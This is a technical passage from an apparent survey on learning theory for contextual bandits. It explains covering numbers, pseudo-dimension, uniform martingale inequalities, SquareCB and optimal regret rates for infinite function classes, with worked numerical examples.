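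David Haussler proved that the empirical covering number of a class with pseudo-dimension d is at most e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d, regardless of sample size. For d = 20 and ε = one in a million, the logarithm of this bound is about 314, close to the 290 of the linear example, though his theorem doesn't require predictions to change smoothly with the parameters. For regression on n independent samples, Ghosh and colleagues give an average squared error of order d/n, up to logarithms, for both linear functions and classes of pseudo-dimension d.

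A small pseudo-dimension and a small sup-norm cover are different properties. For example, the class of Lipschitz functions has finite sup-norm covers at every scale but infinite pseudo-dimension, because a slowly varying function can still go slightly above or below one half at any number of separate points.

Empirical covers give weaker constants than sup-norm covers. For i.i.d. contexts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound for one action at a time in which 16 ln N becomes

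100εT + 320 ln(expected covering number),

plus terms in ln T and ln(1/δ). They then add the bounds for all actions. Suppose each of ten advertisements has its own threshold, T is a million and the confidence is 95%. Using the 1,000,001 patterns as the cover, the total comes to about 166,000, or 0.17 per visitor, which is almost no information. A finite class with a million functions per advertisement would give about 2,700. The rate in T is still the fast one, but it takes far more visitors before the bound is useful.

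The proof also relies on i.i.d. contexts, because the centers depend on the sample. If an opponent picks contexts in response to the learner, the proof needs sequential covers, which are larger. Counting floating-point thresholds works even against such an opponent if the machine stores both x and θ as 32-bit numbers, since there are then at most 2³² distinct thresholds and ln N is about 22. But if x can take values between the stored ones, the nearest stored threshold may be wrong by 1 on every visitor the opponent sends.

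### One scale or many

Up to constants, the bound on total squared error is εT + H(ε). For a class with d parameters, making ε ten times smaller adds only about 2.3d to H, so setting ε = 1/T adds little to the bound. When H(ε) grows as (1/ε)^p, the two terms balance at ε = T^(−1/(p+1)), and the total is of order T^(p/(p+1)). For Lipschitz functions of one variable, p = 1, so with a million rounds ε is 0.001 and the total is about 1,000.

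The term εT is pessimistic. It allows for the possibility that replacing f by its center shifts the loss in the same direction in every round, although much of that shift is noise that averages out. Chaining takes advantage of this by using covers at many scales, each twice as fine as the one before. A chain of centers leads from a coarse approximation of f to a very fine one. Over T rounds, the noise in each link is about √T times the length of the link, and a union bound over all links at scale ε multiplies this by √H(ε). Adding up the links gives a total of order

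H(r) + √T × ∫ √H(ε) dε + αT,

where the integral runs from the finest scale α to the coarsest scale r. Setting r = α gives back the single-scale bound. With sup-norm covers, chaining also works on data the learner chose itself, because the centers are fixed in advance.

If p is less than 2, the integral stays finite as α goes to zero, and the total falls to T^(p/(p+2)). If p is greater than 2, the finest links contribute too much, so the chain has to stop at α = T^(−1/p), and the total is T^(1−1/p). For parametric classes, chaining improves only logarithmic factors, so a single scale is enough.

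A learner can also choose only among the centers of a sup-norm cover. The true function f\* may not be a center, but some center g lies within ε of it, so the mean excess loss of g, (g − f\*)², is at most ε². The total becomes ε²T + H(ε), which is of order T^(p/(p+2)) at the best ε, for every p. However, searching the cover is computationally difficult. For p = 1 and a million rounds, the best ε is 0.01 and the cover has about e¹⁰⁰ centers, whereas ordinary least-squares software fits the full class directly.

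The table compares the total squared error for T = 1,000,000, without constants or logarithms.

| p | One scale | Chaining | Fitting only the centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 63,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |

Since regret grows as the square root of K × T × this total squared error, reducing the error tenfold reduces the regret bound by a factor of about three. Foster et al. and *Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds* both use a single scale for their infinite classes, so their bounds are good for parametric classes but loose for richer ones.

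### Choosing a cover

Someone who has a finite-class proof and wants to apply it to an infinite class can proceed as follows.

1. Check whether predictions change smoothly with a bounded vector of d parameters. If they do, use a sup-norm cover at scale 1/T and replace ln N by d ln(1 + 2cT), for parameter vectors of length at most 1. This works however the contexts arise.
2. If predictions jump, as thresholds and decision trees do, and the contexts are i.i.d., find the pseudo-dimension and use an empirical cover. Allow for constants about twenty times larger, and for a separate cost for each action.
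3. If the entropy grows as (1/ε)^p, choose ε by balancing εT against H(ε), and use chaining if the loss in rate matters. For p above 2, compare the result with what a learner restricted to the centers would achieve.
4. Multiply the entropy by K and compare it with T. If the product is larger, the regret bound exceeds the number of rounds, and the class needs a further restriction, such as a limit on the norms of the weights.

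## Controlling all functions at once on data the learner chose

Freedman's inequality applies only to functions fixed in advance, so it can't be applied directly to the centers of an empirical cover, which depend on the data. A sup-norm cover avoids this problem, but thresholds and other classes whose functions jump have no useful sup-norm cover. For these classes, the proof needs another way to control infinitely many functions at once.

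### How the classical proof uses independence

For independent data, statisticians get around this with a ghost sample, a second sample that exists only in the proof. If some function's average on the real sample is far from its true mean, its average on the ghost sample is probably close to that mean, so the two averages differ. A coin flip for each round then decides whether to swap the real and ghost observations. Since the observations are independent, the swapped samples are as likely as the original ones. Once all the observations are held fixed, only the coin flips are random, so the empirical cover is a fixed list and a union bound over it works.

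The swap does not work on a bandit learner's data. If the first visitor had not clicked, the site would have shown different advertisements afterwards, so the rest of the sample would not be consistent with the changed first outcome.

The conclusion can fail along with the proof. Suppose a site has one advertisement, which visitors click with probability 3/4 if their context is at or above a threshold θ and 1/4 if it is below. The true threshold is 1, and every visitor has a context below 1, so everyone clicks with probability 1/4. An opponent chooses the contexts, starting at 1/2, the middle of the interval from 0 to 1. After a click, the next context is the middle of the lower half, and after a non-click it is the middle of the upper half. The opponent keeps halving the remaining interval.

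After T rounds, any threshold inside the remaining interval predicts 3/4 for exactly the visitors who clicked and 1/4 for those who did not. Its squared loss is 1/16 in every round, while the true function's loss averages 3/16, so the threshold fits the data better by about T/8 in total. Yet its prediction is off by 1/2 for a quarter of the visitors, which puts it at a squared distance of T/16 from the true function. With a million visitors, the threshold's total loss is lower by about 125,000, and its squared distance is 62,500. For i.i.d. contexts, the bound in the previous section limits the squared distance of the best-fitting threshold to about 17,000.

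### Covers on trees

Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities*, study how far martingales can deviate for a whole class of functions at once. They measure the size of the class with sequential covers, which they had introduced earlier with Ambuj Tewari. These covers are defined on a binary tree of depth T with a context at every node. A path starts at the root and turns left or right according to coin flips, so the context in round t can depend on all earlier flips. Each center of a cover is a tree of the same shape with a number at every node. The centers form a cover at scale ε if, for every function f and every path, some center's numbers along that path are within ε of f's predictions on average. The center may differ from path to path, even for the same f.

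The sequential covering number of the worst tree is at least as large as the empirical covering number, because a tree with the same context at every node of each level is an ordinary sample. It is at most the sup-norm covering number, because every function is close to its sup-norm center at every node. Finite classes and classes with d smooth parameters therefore have small sequential covers.

Thresholds do not have small sequential covers. In a tree with 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, and so on, each path is a binary search. For every path, some threshold takes the value 1 at exactly the nodes where the path turns left. Along a random path, these values are fair coin flips, each independent of a center's value at that node, so the average distance between a center and the matching threshold is about 1/2. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, one center gets within 0.1 on at most a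 fraction e^(−0.32T) of the paths. A sequential cover therefore needs at least e^(0.32T) centers, while an empirical cover at the same scale needs only five. Replacing ln N with the sequential entropy 0.32T in √(KT ln N) gives a bound that exceeds T for any K above 3.

The large cover reflects a real difficulty. Suppose a site has two advertisements. A gets a click exactly when the context is at least θ, while B earns exactly 1/2 from every visitor. An opponent draws θ at random from [0,1] and sets each visitor's context to the midpoint of the interval in which θ could still lie, given the earlier contexts. The learner can infer from each new context how all the earlier ones compared with θ, but θ is equally likely to lie on either side of the new one. Both advertisements therefore earn 1/2 on average, whatever the learner does. The best policy earns 1 when the context is at least θ and 1/2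 otherwise, or 3/4 on average. The learner therefore loses an average of 1/4 per round, for a total of T/4 over T rounds, or 250,000 clicks with a million visitors.

This opponent does not react to the learner, because θ determines every context in advance. The rewards also have no noise, and seeing both of them in every round would not help. Finite precision does limit the loss. If contexts and thresholds are 32-bit numbers, the interval cannot be divided further after 32 rounds, and the expected loss is 8 clicks.

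The same two advertisements are easy to choose between when contexts are i.i.d. Suppose the learner shows A whenever the earlier rounds do not settle its value, and otherwise shows the better advertisement. It loses 1/2 only when a new context is below θ and larger than every earlier context below θ. In round t this has probability at most 1/t, since each of the first t contexts is equally likely to be the largest one below θ. The expected regret is therefore at most half of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T, which is about 7 clicks for a million visitors.

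Rakhlin and Sridharan prove that sequential covers are essentially unavoidable for arbitrary dependent data. If a class satisfies a uniform bound of a certain form for every dependent process, its sequential complexity cannot grow faster than that bound. They measure this complexity by how well the class can match random signs along the paths of a tree. Thresholds match about T/2 of the signs on the midpoint tree, so their worst-case deviations grow in proportion to T.

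Their method also gives good bounds for some infinite classes, such as all linear functions whose coefficient vector has length at most 1. A simple gradient algorithm has regret at most √T on every sequence of T vectors of length at most 1. When the vectors are martingale steps, this regret bound implies that the length of their sum is at most √T plus a single ordinary martingale, to which Azuma–Hoeffding applies. This length is also the largest value that any function in the class takes on the sum. For T = 1,000,000, it is at most about 3,450 with 95% confidence, in any number of dimensions. The bound holds even if an opponent picks the data, but it is of order √T, so on its own it gives only the slow rate.

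### When the past affects only which rewards the learner sees

In the usual bandit model with i.i.d. contexts, the learner has much less influence over the data than the opponent on the tree does. Its past rewards determine which advertisement it shows next, but not who visits. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used this limit to prove a uniform version of Freedman's inequality for any class with finite pseudo-dimension.

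COAL is an active learning algorithm for i.i.d. examples in which each of K possible labels has a cost. The learner tries to find the lowest-cost label for each example while looking up as few costs as possible. COAL keeps the regressors that fit the costs seen so far. It looks up a label's cost only if that label could still have the lowest cost and the remaining regressors disagree enough about it. Earlier costs therefore determine later queries, just as earlier clicks determine later advertisements.

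Fix one label and let Qₜ be 1 if the learner looks up its cost in round t and 0 if not. Multiply the excess loss of a regressor g in round t by Qₜ, so that rounds without a query count as zero. As before, let Z be the sum of these excess losses, and S the sum of their means given the past. Let each label have its own regressor from a class of pseudo-dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ,

S ≤ 2Z + 2ν and Z ≤ 1.5S + ν, where ν = 324 × (d ln T + ln(8eK(d+1)T²/δ)).

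Both inequalities hold simultaneously for every regressor in the class, every label and every stretch of consecutive rounds. The margin ν grows only as ln T, so the bound keeps the fast rate. The proof adapts the ghost-sample argument.

1. For each round, draw a fresh example from the same distribution and apply to it the query rule that the learner used in that round. Given the real history, these ghost rounds are independent of each other. If some regressor's real sum is far from its mean, then with probability at least one half it is also far from its ghost sum. The proof sets aside a fraction of the squared distance as a negative term, for use in step 3.
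2. Swap real and ghost rounds at random, starting from the last. Nothing comes after the last round, so swapping it is harmless. Swapping the round before it would change the last query decision, so the proof first replaces that decision by the worse of "query" and "don't query". Working back to the first round produces a tree of zeros and ones, one for each possible query decision.
3. Consider a single regressor, with the contexts and the tree held fixed. The random signs add noise whose variance in each round is proportional to the squared distance between the regressor and the truth. The negative term from step 1 is also proportional to that distance and cancels the noise. The probability of a deviation τ is then of order e^(−2τ/625), regardless of T.
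4. Take an ordinary empirical cover on the contexts. The tree can only switch rounds on or off, so it cannot increase the distance between a regressor and its center. Haussler's bound then limits the number of centers.

This tree contains only query decisions, whereas the trees of Rakhlin and Sridharan contain contexts. Because new examples and their costs do not depend on the past, no dependence remains once the proof covers every possible query decision.

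The constant is large. For d = 10, K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 138 and the second is 38, which makes ν about 57,200. To protect the true regressor, an elimination rule needs a tolerance of at least ν/t on the average loss after t examples. Average losses differ by at most 1, so such a rule cannot drop any regressor in the first 57,200 examples. COAL uses a tolerance of 3ν/t, so it drops nothing until about 172,000 examples. For a finite class of e^138 regressors, whose logarithm equals the d ln T above, the corresponding bound of Foster and colleagues has a margin of about 2,750, compared with 2ν, or 114,400, here.

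Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, and in their experiments they had to replace the theoretical tolerance with a tuned parameter. One of their datasets has 781,000 news articles with 47,000 features each, so ν would be about 200 million for linear regressors. With the tuned parameter, COAL needed one-sixteenth as many queries as ordinary learning on these articles and still reached a lower test cost.

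### From queries to advertisements

Foster and colleagues adapted the inequality to bandits in 2018. For each advertisement, the indicator "the site showed this advertisement" replaces Qₜ, and each advertisement has its own regressor from a common base class. They start from an intermediate step of the proof, where the cover's scale is not yet fixed, and take a union bound over about ln T possible scales. This gives the bound for empirical covers from the previous section, whose margin C automatically uses the best scale. With the same numbers as above, C is about 55,000 per advertisement, half of 2ν.

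Adding the margins for ten advertisements gives 550,000, or 0.55 per visitor. This is uninformative, because predicting 1/2 for everyone gives a squared error of at most 0.25. With a hundred million visitors, the average falls to about 0.007, because C grows only logarithmically.

Their regret theorem for infinite classes uses C in the same way as its finite version uses the logarithm of the class size. It gives regret of order

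T^(3/4) · C^(1/4) · √(θ₀K ln T).

Here θ₀ is a disagreement coefficient, which is small if nearly optimal regressors disagree about the best action in only a few contexts. If the best action's expected reward exceeds every other action's by at least γ in every context, the regret bound is of order θ₀K²C(ln T)²/γ². Neither bound requires a sup-norm cover, so both apply to thresholds. But for d = 10, the T^(3/4) bound falls below T only after about four billion visitors, even with θ₀ = 1 and no other constant factor.

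The argument also works when all K advertisements share parameters instead of each having its own regressor. The tree in step 2 then holds the chosen action, one of K possibilities, instead of a zero or one. The cover has to be close to the regressors on every action for each observed context, including the actions the learner did not choose. A cover K times finer achieves this and adds only about d ln K to the entropy.

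This fails with a continuum of actions, because the learner can then choose actions as an adversary would. Suppose the action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward probability is 3/4 at or above a threshold and 1/4 below it. A learner that moves down after each success and up after each failure, halving its interval every time, will collect data in which a wrong threshold fits the noise perfectly. With a continuum of actions, the proof therefore has to use a cover that is close at every action the learner could reach.

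A learner can also avoid these difficulties by refitting only between batches, because its policy is then fixed within each batch and the data it collects there are independent.

### Is the extension trivial?

Several papers state their results for finite classes and describe the infinite case as easy. Whether it is easy depends on the class and on who picks the contexts. The table shows what replaces ln N in the bound on total squared error, omitting constants.

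| Class | i.i.d. contexts, K actions | Contexts chosen by an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| N functions | ln N | ln N |
| d smooth, bounded parameters | d ln T | d ln T |
| Pseudo-dimension d | d ln T per action, with constants about 20 times larger | no general bound |
| Lipschitz functions | a power of T below 1 | a power of T below 1 |

Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm called AdaCB for i.i.d. contexts and finitely many actions. They prove its guarantees for finite classes and write that the analysis "trivially generalizes" if one replaces the logarithm of the class size with a measure such as the pseudo-dimension. The claim is correct in their setting because the uniform inequality for data with adaptive queries supplies the missing step. That inequality is not trivial, and its proof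 takes several pages.

AdaCB's regret is logarithmic in T if the best action leads by a fixed gap Δ and a second disagreement coefficient stays small. This coefficient compares the probability of meeting a context on which some policy close to the best one disagrees with it to how close those policies are. For thresholds it is at most 2 under any distribution of contexts, because policies that differ from the best one with probability at most ε can do so only in a region of probability ε on either side of θ. The gap in the two-advertisement problem is 1/2, so AdaCB has logarithmic regret there when the contexts are i.i.d. An opponent who picks midpoints can still force a regret of T/4 with the same class and gap.

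For other classes, replacing the logarithm addresses only one factor in the regret bound. The disagreement coefficient can be as large as 1/ε, and AdaCB's guarantee is then of order √T. The same paper proves that for some finite classes, regret must be proportional to the class size divided by Δ, so not every infinite class of moderate pseudo-dimension allows logarithmic regret.

*Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds* assumes a finite class "mainly for illustrative purposes". Its extension to smooth parametric classes uses a sup-norm cover, so dependence between rounds is not a problem in the estimation step. The algorithm still needs i.i.d. contexts because its confidence bounds are averages over the context distribution. The parametric extension does not cover threshold functions.

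Extending Levy and Mansour's results to infinite classes takes more care than their word "straightforward" suggests, because the textbook they refer to deals with independent samples. Their conclusion says the results can be "immediately extended" with suitable discretizations or learning dimensions. In their proof, the class size N enters through a bound of 68 ln(4Nt³/δ) on the squared distance between the fitted regressor and the truth, summed over all the policies the algorithm has used. Those policies depend on earlier losses, so a theorem for independent samples does not give this bound.

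Both routes the paper mentions can be made to work, however. For smooth parametric classes, discretizing with a sup-norm cover, which contains a close approximation to each function at every input, replaces ln N by about d ln T. For a class with finite pseudo-dimension, the uniform inequality applies because the paper assumes i.i.d. contexts and finitely many actions. The algorithm's exploration bonus also contains ln N, so it has to grow with the new margin. For richer classes, regret grows faster than √T. With Lipschitz functions of one input, for example, chaining gives a squared error that grows as T^(1/3) and a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3).

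### Bounds that adapt to the variance

The inequality with ν relies on realizability, because the noise has to shrink with the squared distance. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and compares the learner with the best policy in a given class. Contexts are i.i.d., but the learner changes its policy every round. To estimate how a policy π would have done, the learner weights each observed loss by the probability that π takes the chosen action, divided by the probability with which the learner took it. It caps the weight at α and prefers policies whose weights vary little.

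Their main tool is an inequality for infinitely many martingales at once. Take a class of processes whose steps never exceed α and whose observed mean square is at most σ². With probability at least 1 − δ, the average deviation over t rounds is, for all of them, at most a constant times

J(σ)/√t + α ln N(σ)/t + σ√(ln(e/δ)/t) + α ln(e/δ)/t.

N(σ) is the number of brackets at scale σ, and J(σ) is the integral of √ln N from 0 to σ. A bracket is a pair of processes that bound a member of the class from below and above in every round. The formula closely resembles Talagrand's inequality for independent data, which Agarwal and colleagues missed in 2012, and the margin again shrinks with the variance. In 2015, Rakhlin and Sridharan proved a bound that adapts partly to each function's variance but needs a small sequential cover. The 2025 inequality uses the variance that the learner can observe,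 so an algorithm can compute its own margin.

To count brackets, Girard and colleagues assume a sup-norm cover of the logarithms of the policies' action probabilities. If two policies' log-probabilities differ by at most 0.1, the probabilities they give to any action differ by at most about 10%. Policies that choose action a with probability proportional to e^(h(x,a)), for a smooth function h with d bounded parameters, have covers of parametric size. Policies that give some action probability zero do not have such covers, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

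The paper suggests mixing every policy with a little random exploration, which removes the infinite values but not the jumps. Suppose there are two actions, and threshold policies choose at random 10% of the time, giving one action probability 0.95 and the other 0.05. At any point between two thresholds, the two policies assign these probabilities in opposite order, so their log-probabilities for each action differ by ln 19, or about 2.9, however close the thresholds are. The cover is therefore still infinite at any scale below about 1.5.

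For classes that qualify, the regret can be far below √T. The theorem assumes that the weights of the best policy relative to any policy π have variance at most a constant times π's regret to the power β, with β between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the regret is of order (ln T)² for parametric classes and T^(p/(2+p)), up to logarithms, if the entropy grows as (1/ε)^p with p below 2. For p = 1 and a million rounds, T^(p/(2+p)) is 100. With β = 1/2 and p = 1, the rate is √T again. The algorithm must solve a generally nonconvex optimization problem in every round, and the paper leaves open whether practical approximations keep these rates.

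### Rewards with heavy tails

All the regret bounds so far assume rewards in a fixed range. If an advertisement earns 1,000 with probability one in a million and nothing otherwise, its reward has a variance of about 1 but a range R of 1,000. The noise enters the excess loss multiplied by 2(f − f\*), so the variance of this product is proportional to the reward's variance σ², and its largest value is proportional to R. Freedman's inequality then bounds the total squared distance by a constant times (σ² + R) ln(N/δ), and in this example R is about a thousand times σ².

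Catoni's estimator, from robust statistics, replaces the ordinary average with one that limits the influence of any single observation, so its error depends on the variance and hardly on the range. It works for one function at a time. The natural way to extend it to a class is a union bound over centers that do not depend on the data, which again requires a sup-norm cover. A cover at scale 1/T is fine enough even for unbounded rewards, because moving f by 1/T changes the sum of the noise terms by at most 2/T times the total size of the noise, so the change is of order σ.

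The noise terms of all linear regressors are determined by one sum, in which each step is a feature vector multiplied by the noise in its reward. Rakhlin and Sridharan bound the length of this sum without limiting the size of any step. Their margin depends on V, the sum of the steps' squared lengths, and W, the sum of the expected squared lengths given the past. If V and W are both close to T, the sum has length at most about 18√T with 95% confidence, compared with 3.4√T when no step can be longer than 1. A single extreme reward increases V and so widens the margin of every regressor in the class.

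## Using online regression, and the best possible rates for infinite classes

Regressor Elimination and COAL evaluate every regressor in the class on data that the learner chose itself, so they need inequalities that hold for all regressors at once. A learner that acts on a single set of predictions needs only a bound on how far those predictions are from f\*. Online regression procedures provide such bounds for many infinite classes.

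### SquareCB

In each round, an online regression oracle receives a context and an action, predicts the reward and then observes it. After T rounds, its total squared loss exceeds that of the best function in F by at most a number Reg. This guarantee must hold for every sequence of contexts, actions and rewards, even if an opponent picks them in response to the predictions.

Foster and Rakhlin showed in 2020 how to turn any such oracle into a bandit learner. Their algorithm, SquareCB, does the following in each round:

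1. It observes the context and computes the oracle's prediction for each of the K actions.
2. It finds the action b with the highest predicted reward.
3. It takes each other action a with probability 1/(μ + γuₐ), where uₐ is the gap between the predicted rewards of b and a. It takes b with the remaining probability.
4. It observes the reward and passes it to the oracle.

The parameter μ equals K, and γ grows roughly as √T, so the learner explores less in each round when there are more rounds.

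Suppose a site has three advertisements with predicted rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 (losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in the paper's notation). With μ = 3 and γ = 100, the site shows the second advertisement with probability 1/(3 + 10), or about 0.08, and the third with probability 1/(3 + 40), or about 0.02, which leaves about 0.90 for the first. With three advertisements and a million regressors, γ = 100 is about right for 100,000 visitors.

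If γ is √(KT/(Reg + ln(2/δ))), then with probability at least 1 − δ

regret ≤ 4√(KT · Reg) + 8√(KT ln(2/δ)).

This holds for adversarial contexts. The regret also depends on how the learner chooses actions. A learner that uses the same oracle but explores uniformly at a fixed rate has regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring all other factors, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

The bound applies to any oracle, but it is only as good as the value of Reg that can be proved for that oracle. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), which uses the same kind of oracle for problems with constraints, suggests a neural network trained by online gradient descent as a practical choice. Ordinary regression software is an offline oracle because it fits a stored dataset. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) provides a framework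 for comparing online and offline oracles.

### Why the class does not appear in the proof

The proof first turns the oracle's regret into a bound on its squared error. The oracle makes its prediction before the reward is revealed, so the difference between its squared loss and that of f\* behaves like the excess loss Y of one fixed regressor. A single use of Freedman's inequality then shows that the oracle's total squared error is at most 2 Reg + 16 ln(2/δ). The proof needs no union bound over the class because it compares the oracle only with f\*.

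The second step converts squared error into regret, one round at a time:

expected regret ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) × (expected squared error of the predictions).

To see why this holds, let a\* be the truly best action, p\* the probability that the learner takes it, and u\* its predicted gap to b. The regret from taking another action a splits into three parts.

- **The oracle may overestimate a.** An overestimate of size e is at most 1/γ + (γ/4)e², so the squared-error term pays for all but 1/γ.
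- **The oracle may predict that a\* is better than a.** This predicted advantage is uₐ − u\*. Each action other than b has probability below 1/(γuₐ), so the average of uₐ is at most (K − 1)/γ, and this part contributes at most (K − 1)/γ − u\*.
- **The oracle may underestimate a\*.** This is the dangerous case, because the learner rarely takes an action that looks bad and so rarely sees the error. The squared-error term counts an error of size e only as (γ/4)p\*e², and the cost left over can be as large as 1/(γp\*). But 1/p\* is K + γu\*, so this cost is K/γ + u\*, and the u\* cancels against the −u\* in the second part.

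If a\* is b, then u\* is zero and p\* is at least 1/K, which again gives K/γ. The three parts add up to 2K/γ.

In the example, 2K/γ is 0.06. If all three predictions are right, the site loses about 0.017 per visitor by exploring. If the third advertisement earns 1.0 instead of the predicted 0.4, the loss rises to 0.20. The expected squared error is then about 0.0084, because the site shows that advertisement to only one visitor in 43. The bound is therefore 0.06 + 25 × 0.0084 = 0.27.

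Summing the one-round inequality over T rounds and choosing γ to balance the two terms gives the regret bound. The inequality does not involve F, and it would hold even if f\* changed every round. Foster and Rakhlin emphasize in their textbook that it holds for any estimator and any f\*. They build the rest of the book on the same idea, which leads to the decision-estimation coefficient.

### From the number of functions to prior mass

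What remains is to find an oracle with a small Reg. For a finite class, Vovk's aggregating algorithm has Reg = 2 ln N. It gives each regressor a weight of 1/N and, after every round, multiplies the weight by e^(−loss/2), where the loss is the regressor's squared error in that round. For predictions and rewards between 0 and 1, there is always a prediction whose loss is at most −2 ln(weighted average of e^(−loss/2)), whatever the reward turns out to be. The algorithm makes that prediction. Since the weighted average is the factor by which the total weight shrinks, the logarithms add up over the rounds:

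total loss ≤ −2 ln(final total weight).

The final total weight is at least the final weight of f\*, which is (1/N) · e^(−L/2), where L is the total loss of f\*. The algorithm's total loss is therefore at most L + 2 ln N. The 2 ln N term does not grow with T, and the bound holds for every sequence of data.

The 1/N in this argument is the starting weight of f\*. If the learner starts with unequal weights, called a prior, ln N becomes the logarithm of one over the prior weight of f\*. This covers some infinite classes. Suppose the regressors form an infinite list and the n-th has prior weight 1/(n(n+1)), so that the weights add up to 1. If f\* is the millionth, Reg is about 55, compared with 28 for a finite class of a million regressors with equal weights.

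In a continuous class every single regressor has prior weight zero, but the regressors close to f\* still have positive weight together. If f differs from f\* by at most h everywhere, its total loss exceeds that of f\* by at most 2hT. With h = 1/T, the argument gives

Reg ≤ 2 ln(1/prior mass of the regressors within 1/T of f\*) + 2.

For linear functions with d parameters and a uniform prior on the unit ball, that mass is at least (1/(2T))^d, so d ln(2T) replaces ln N. With d = 20 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this is about 290, the same as the metric entropy of the class at scale 1/T.

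No two thresholds are close in sup-norm, so for the threshold class the mass is zero and the bound is infinite. The aggregating algorithm can still do well, because every regressor that fits the observed data about as well as f\* adds to the final weight. Suppose the contexts are i.i.d. uniform on [0,1] and the prior on θ is also uniform. The thresholds that agree with the true one on all T contexts form an interval of length about 2/T, and Reg is about 2 ln(T/2), or 26 for a million rounds. Against the opponent who always picks the midpoint, the interval has length 2^(−T), so the bound grows by 1.4 per round and is useless. A uniform prior can also fail with i.i.d. contexts if they cluster in a tiny region around θ, and the learner doesn't know in advance where that will be.

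Vovk (2006), in *Metric entropy in competitive on-line prediction*, shows that known bounds on metric entropy lead directly to bounds for online prediction, with weaker guarantees for classes of larger entropy. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, point out that aggregation needs a sup-norm cover outside simple parametric classes, while statistical learning from independent data needs only an empirical cover.

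Other oracles avoid covers altogether. The table shows what Foster and Rakhlin obtain from some of them, without constants.

| Class | Oracle | Reg | Regret of SquareCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| N functions | Aggregating algorithm | ln N | √(KT ln N) |
| Linear, d features | Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster | d ln(T/d) | √(dKT ln(T/d)) |
| Linear, any number of features | Online gradient descent | √T | √K · T^(3/4) |
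| Generalized linear, slope at least c | Newton-style GLMtron | d ln(T)/c² | √(dKT ln T)/c |

The second and third rows describe the same functions, with parameter and feature vectors of length at most 1. For a million rounds, the third bound is smaller once there are more than about 110 features. Each update of the third row's method also takes time proportional to d instead of d².

The last row includes the logistic model of click probability, which the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues did not strictly cover. The constant c can make the bound weak. When click rates are near 1%, the slope of the logistic curve is near 0.01, so dividing by c multiplies the bound by about 100. A simpler version of GLMtron does not need a lower limit on the slope and has regret of order T^(3/4).

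### Thompson sampling with a prior

Thompson sampling also keeps weights on regressors. In each round it draws one regressor with probability proportional to its weight and takes the action for which that regressor predicts the highest reward. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example in which Thompson sampling learns very slowly. There are two actions, and all N regressors correctly predict a reward of 0.5 for the first. The true regressor predicts 1 for the second action, and the others predict at most 0.4. Taking the first action gives no information about which regressor is right, so the weights stay equal until the learner draws the true one, which has probability 1/N in each round. With N = T = 1,000,000, the expected regret is at least 184,000.

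Zhang's remedy is to give extra weight to regressors that predict high rewards for their best action. For a finite class, the expected regret is then at most

4√((K + 2)T ln N),

even if an opponent picks the contexts. For ten actions, a million rounds and a million regressors, this is about 51,500. For a class with d smooth parameters, the proof uses the prior mass of a ball of radius 1/T around the true parameter, and ln N becomes roughly d ln(dT).

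Zhang's bounds are on the average regret, so a single run could do much worse. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2026) proves bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ, with a leading term of order √(T × D × M). Here D measures how hard exploration is and is at most d for linear rewards, and M = log(1/p), where p is the prior mass of the regressors within 1/T of f\* in sup-norm. For linear rewards the regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, and does not depend on the number of actions. These bounds are also not useful for thresholds, because M is infinite.

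Sampling a regressor using the modified weights usually requires approximate simulation, while SquareCB needs only K predictions per round. Zhang ran such a simulation on a linear problem with 100 parameters, and the extra weight on optimistic regressors lowered the regret.

### The best possible rate

For classes whose entropy grows as (1/ε)^p, Foster and Rakhlin found the best possible dependence on T. They assume that contexts are i.i.d. and that each action has its own reward function from a common base class, so data about one advertisement say nothing about another. They measure the entropy of the base class with empirical covers. The optimal regret is then, up to logarithms, of order

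T^((1+p)/(2+p)).

The lower bound again uses many separate bandit problems. A class with exponent p contains functions that can go up or down by Δ independently at about (1/Δ)^p contexts. Suppose one action always earns 1/2 and the other earns slightly more or less, depending on the context. The learner then faces a separate two-armed bandit problem in each context and needs about 1/Δ² visits to solve each one. If Δ = T^(−1/(2+p)), there are too few visits to do this, and the learner loses about Δ in a constant fraction of rounds. For p = 1 and a million rounds, Δ is 0.01 and there are about 100 contexts with 10,000 visits each, so the regret is of order 10,000.

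The construction may need to add functions to the class, although this does not change p. The theorem therefore shows that for each exponent some class is this hard, but not that every class with that exponent is.

For the matching upper bound, Foster and Rakhlin run SquareCB with the aggregating algorithm on an empirical cover. The learner does not know the context distribution, so it cannot build a good cover in advance. Instead, it works in epochs, each about e times as long as the one before, and starts each epoch by building a new cover from the contexts so far. Since contexts are i.i.d., functions that are close on past contexts are also close on average on future ones. Because each action has its own function, this argument applies to one action at a time, however the learner chose its actions.

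If the regression oracle fits only the centers of a sup-norm cover at scale ε, its regret is of order ε²T + (1/ε)^p, which is T^(p/(2+p)) at the best ε. SquareCB's regret bound then scales as √(T × this regret), or T^((1+p)/(2+p)).

The table gives examples for a million rounds, without constants or the dependence on K.

| Class | p | Rate | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of one input with a Lipschitz derivative | 0.5 | T^0.6 | 4,000 |
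| Lipschitz functions of one input | 1 | T^0.667 | 10,000 |
| Linear functions, unlimited number of features | 2 | T^0.75 | 31,600 |
| Neural networks with suitably bounded weight norms | 2 | T^0.75 | 31,600 |
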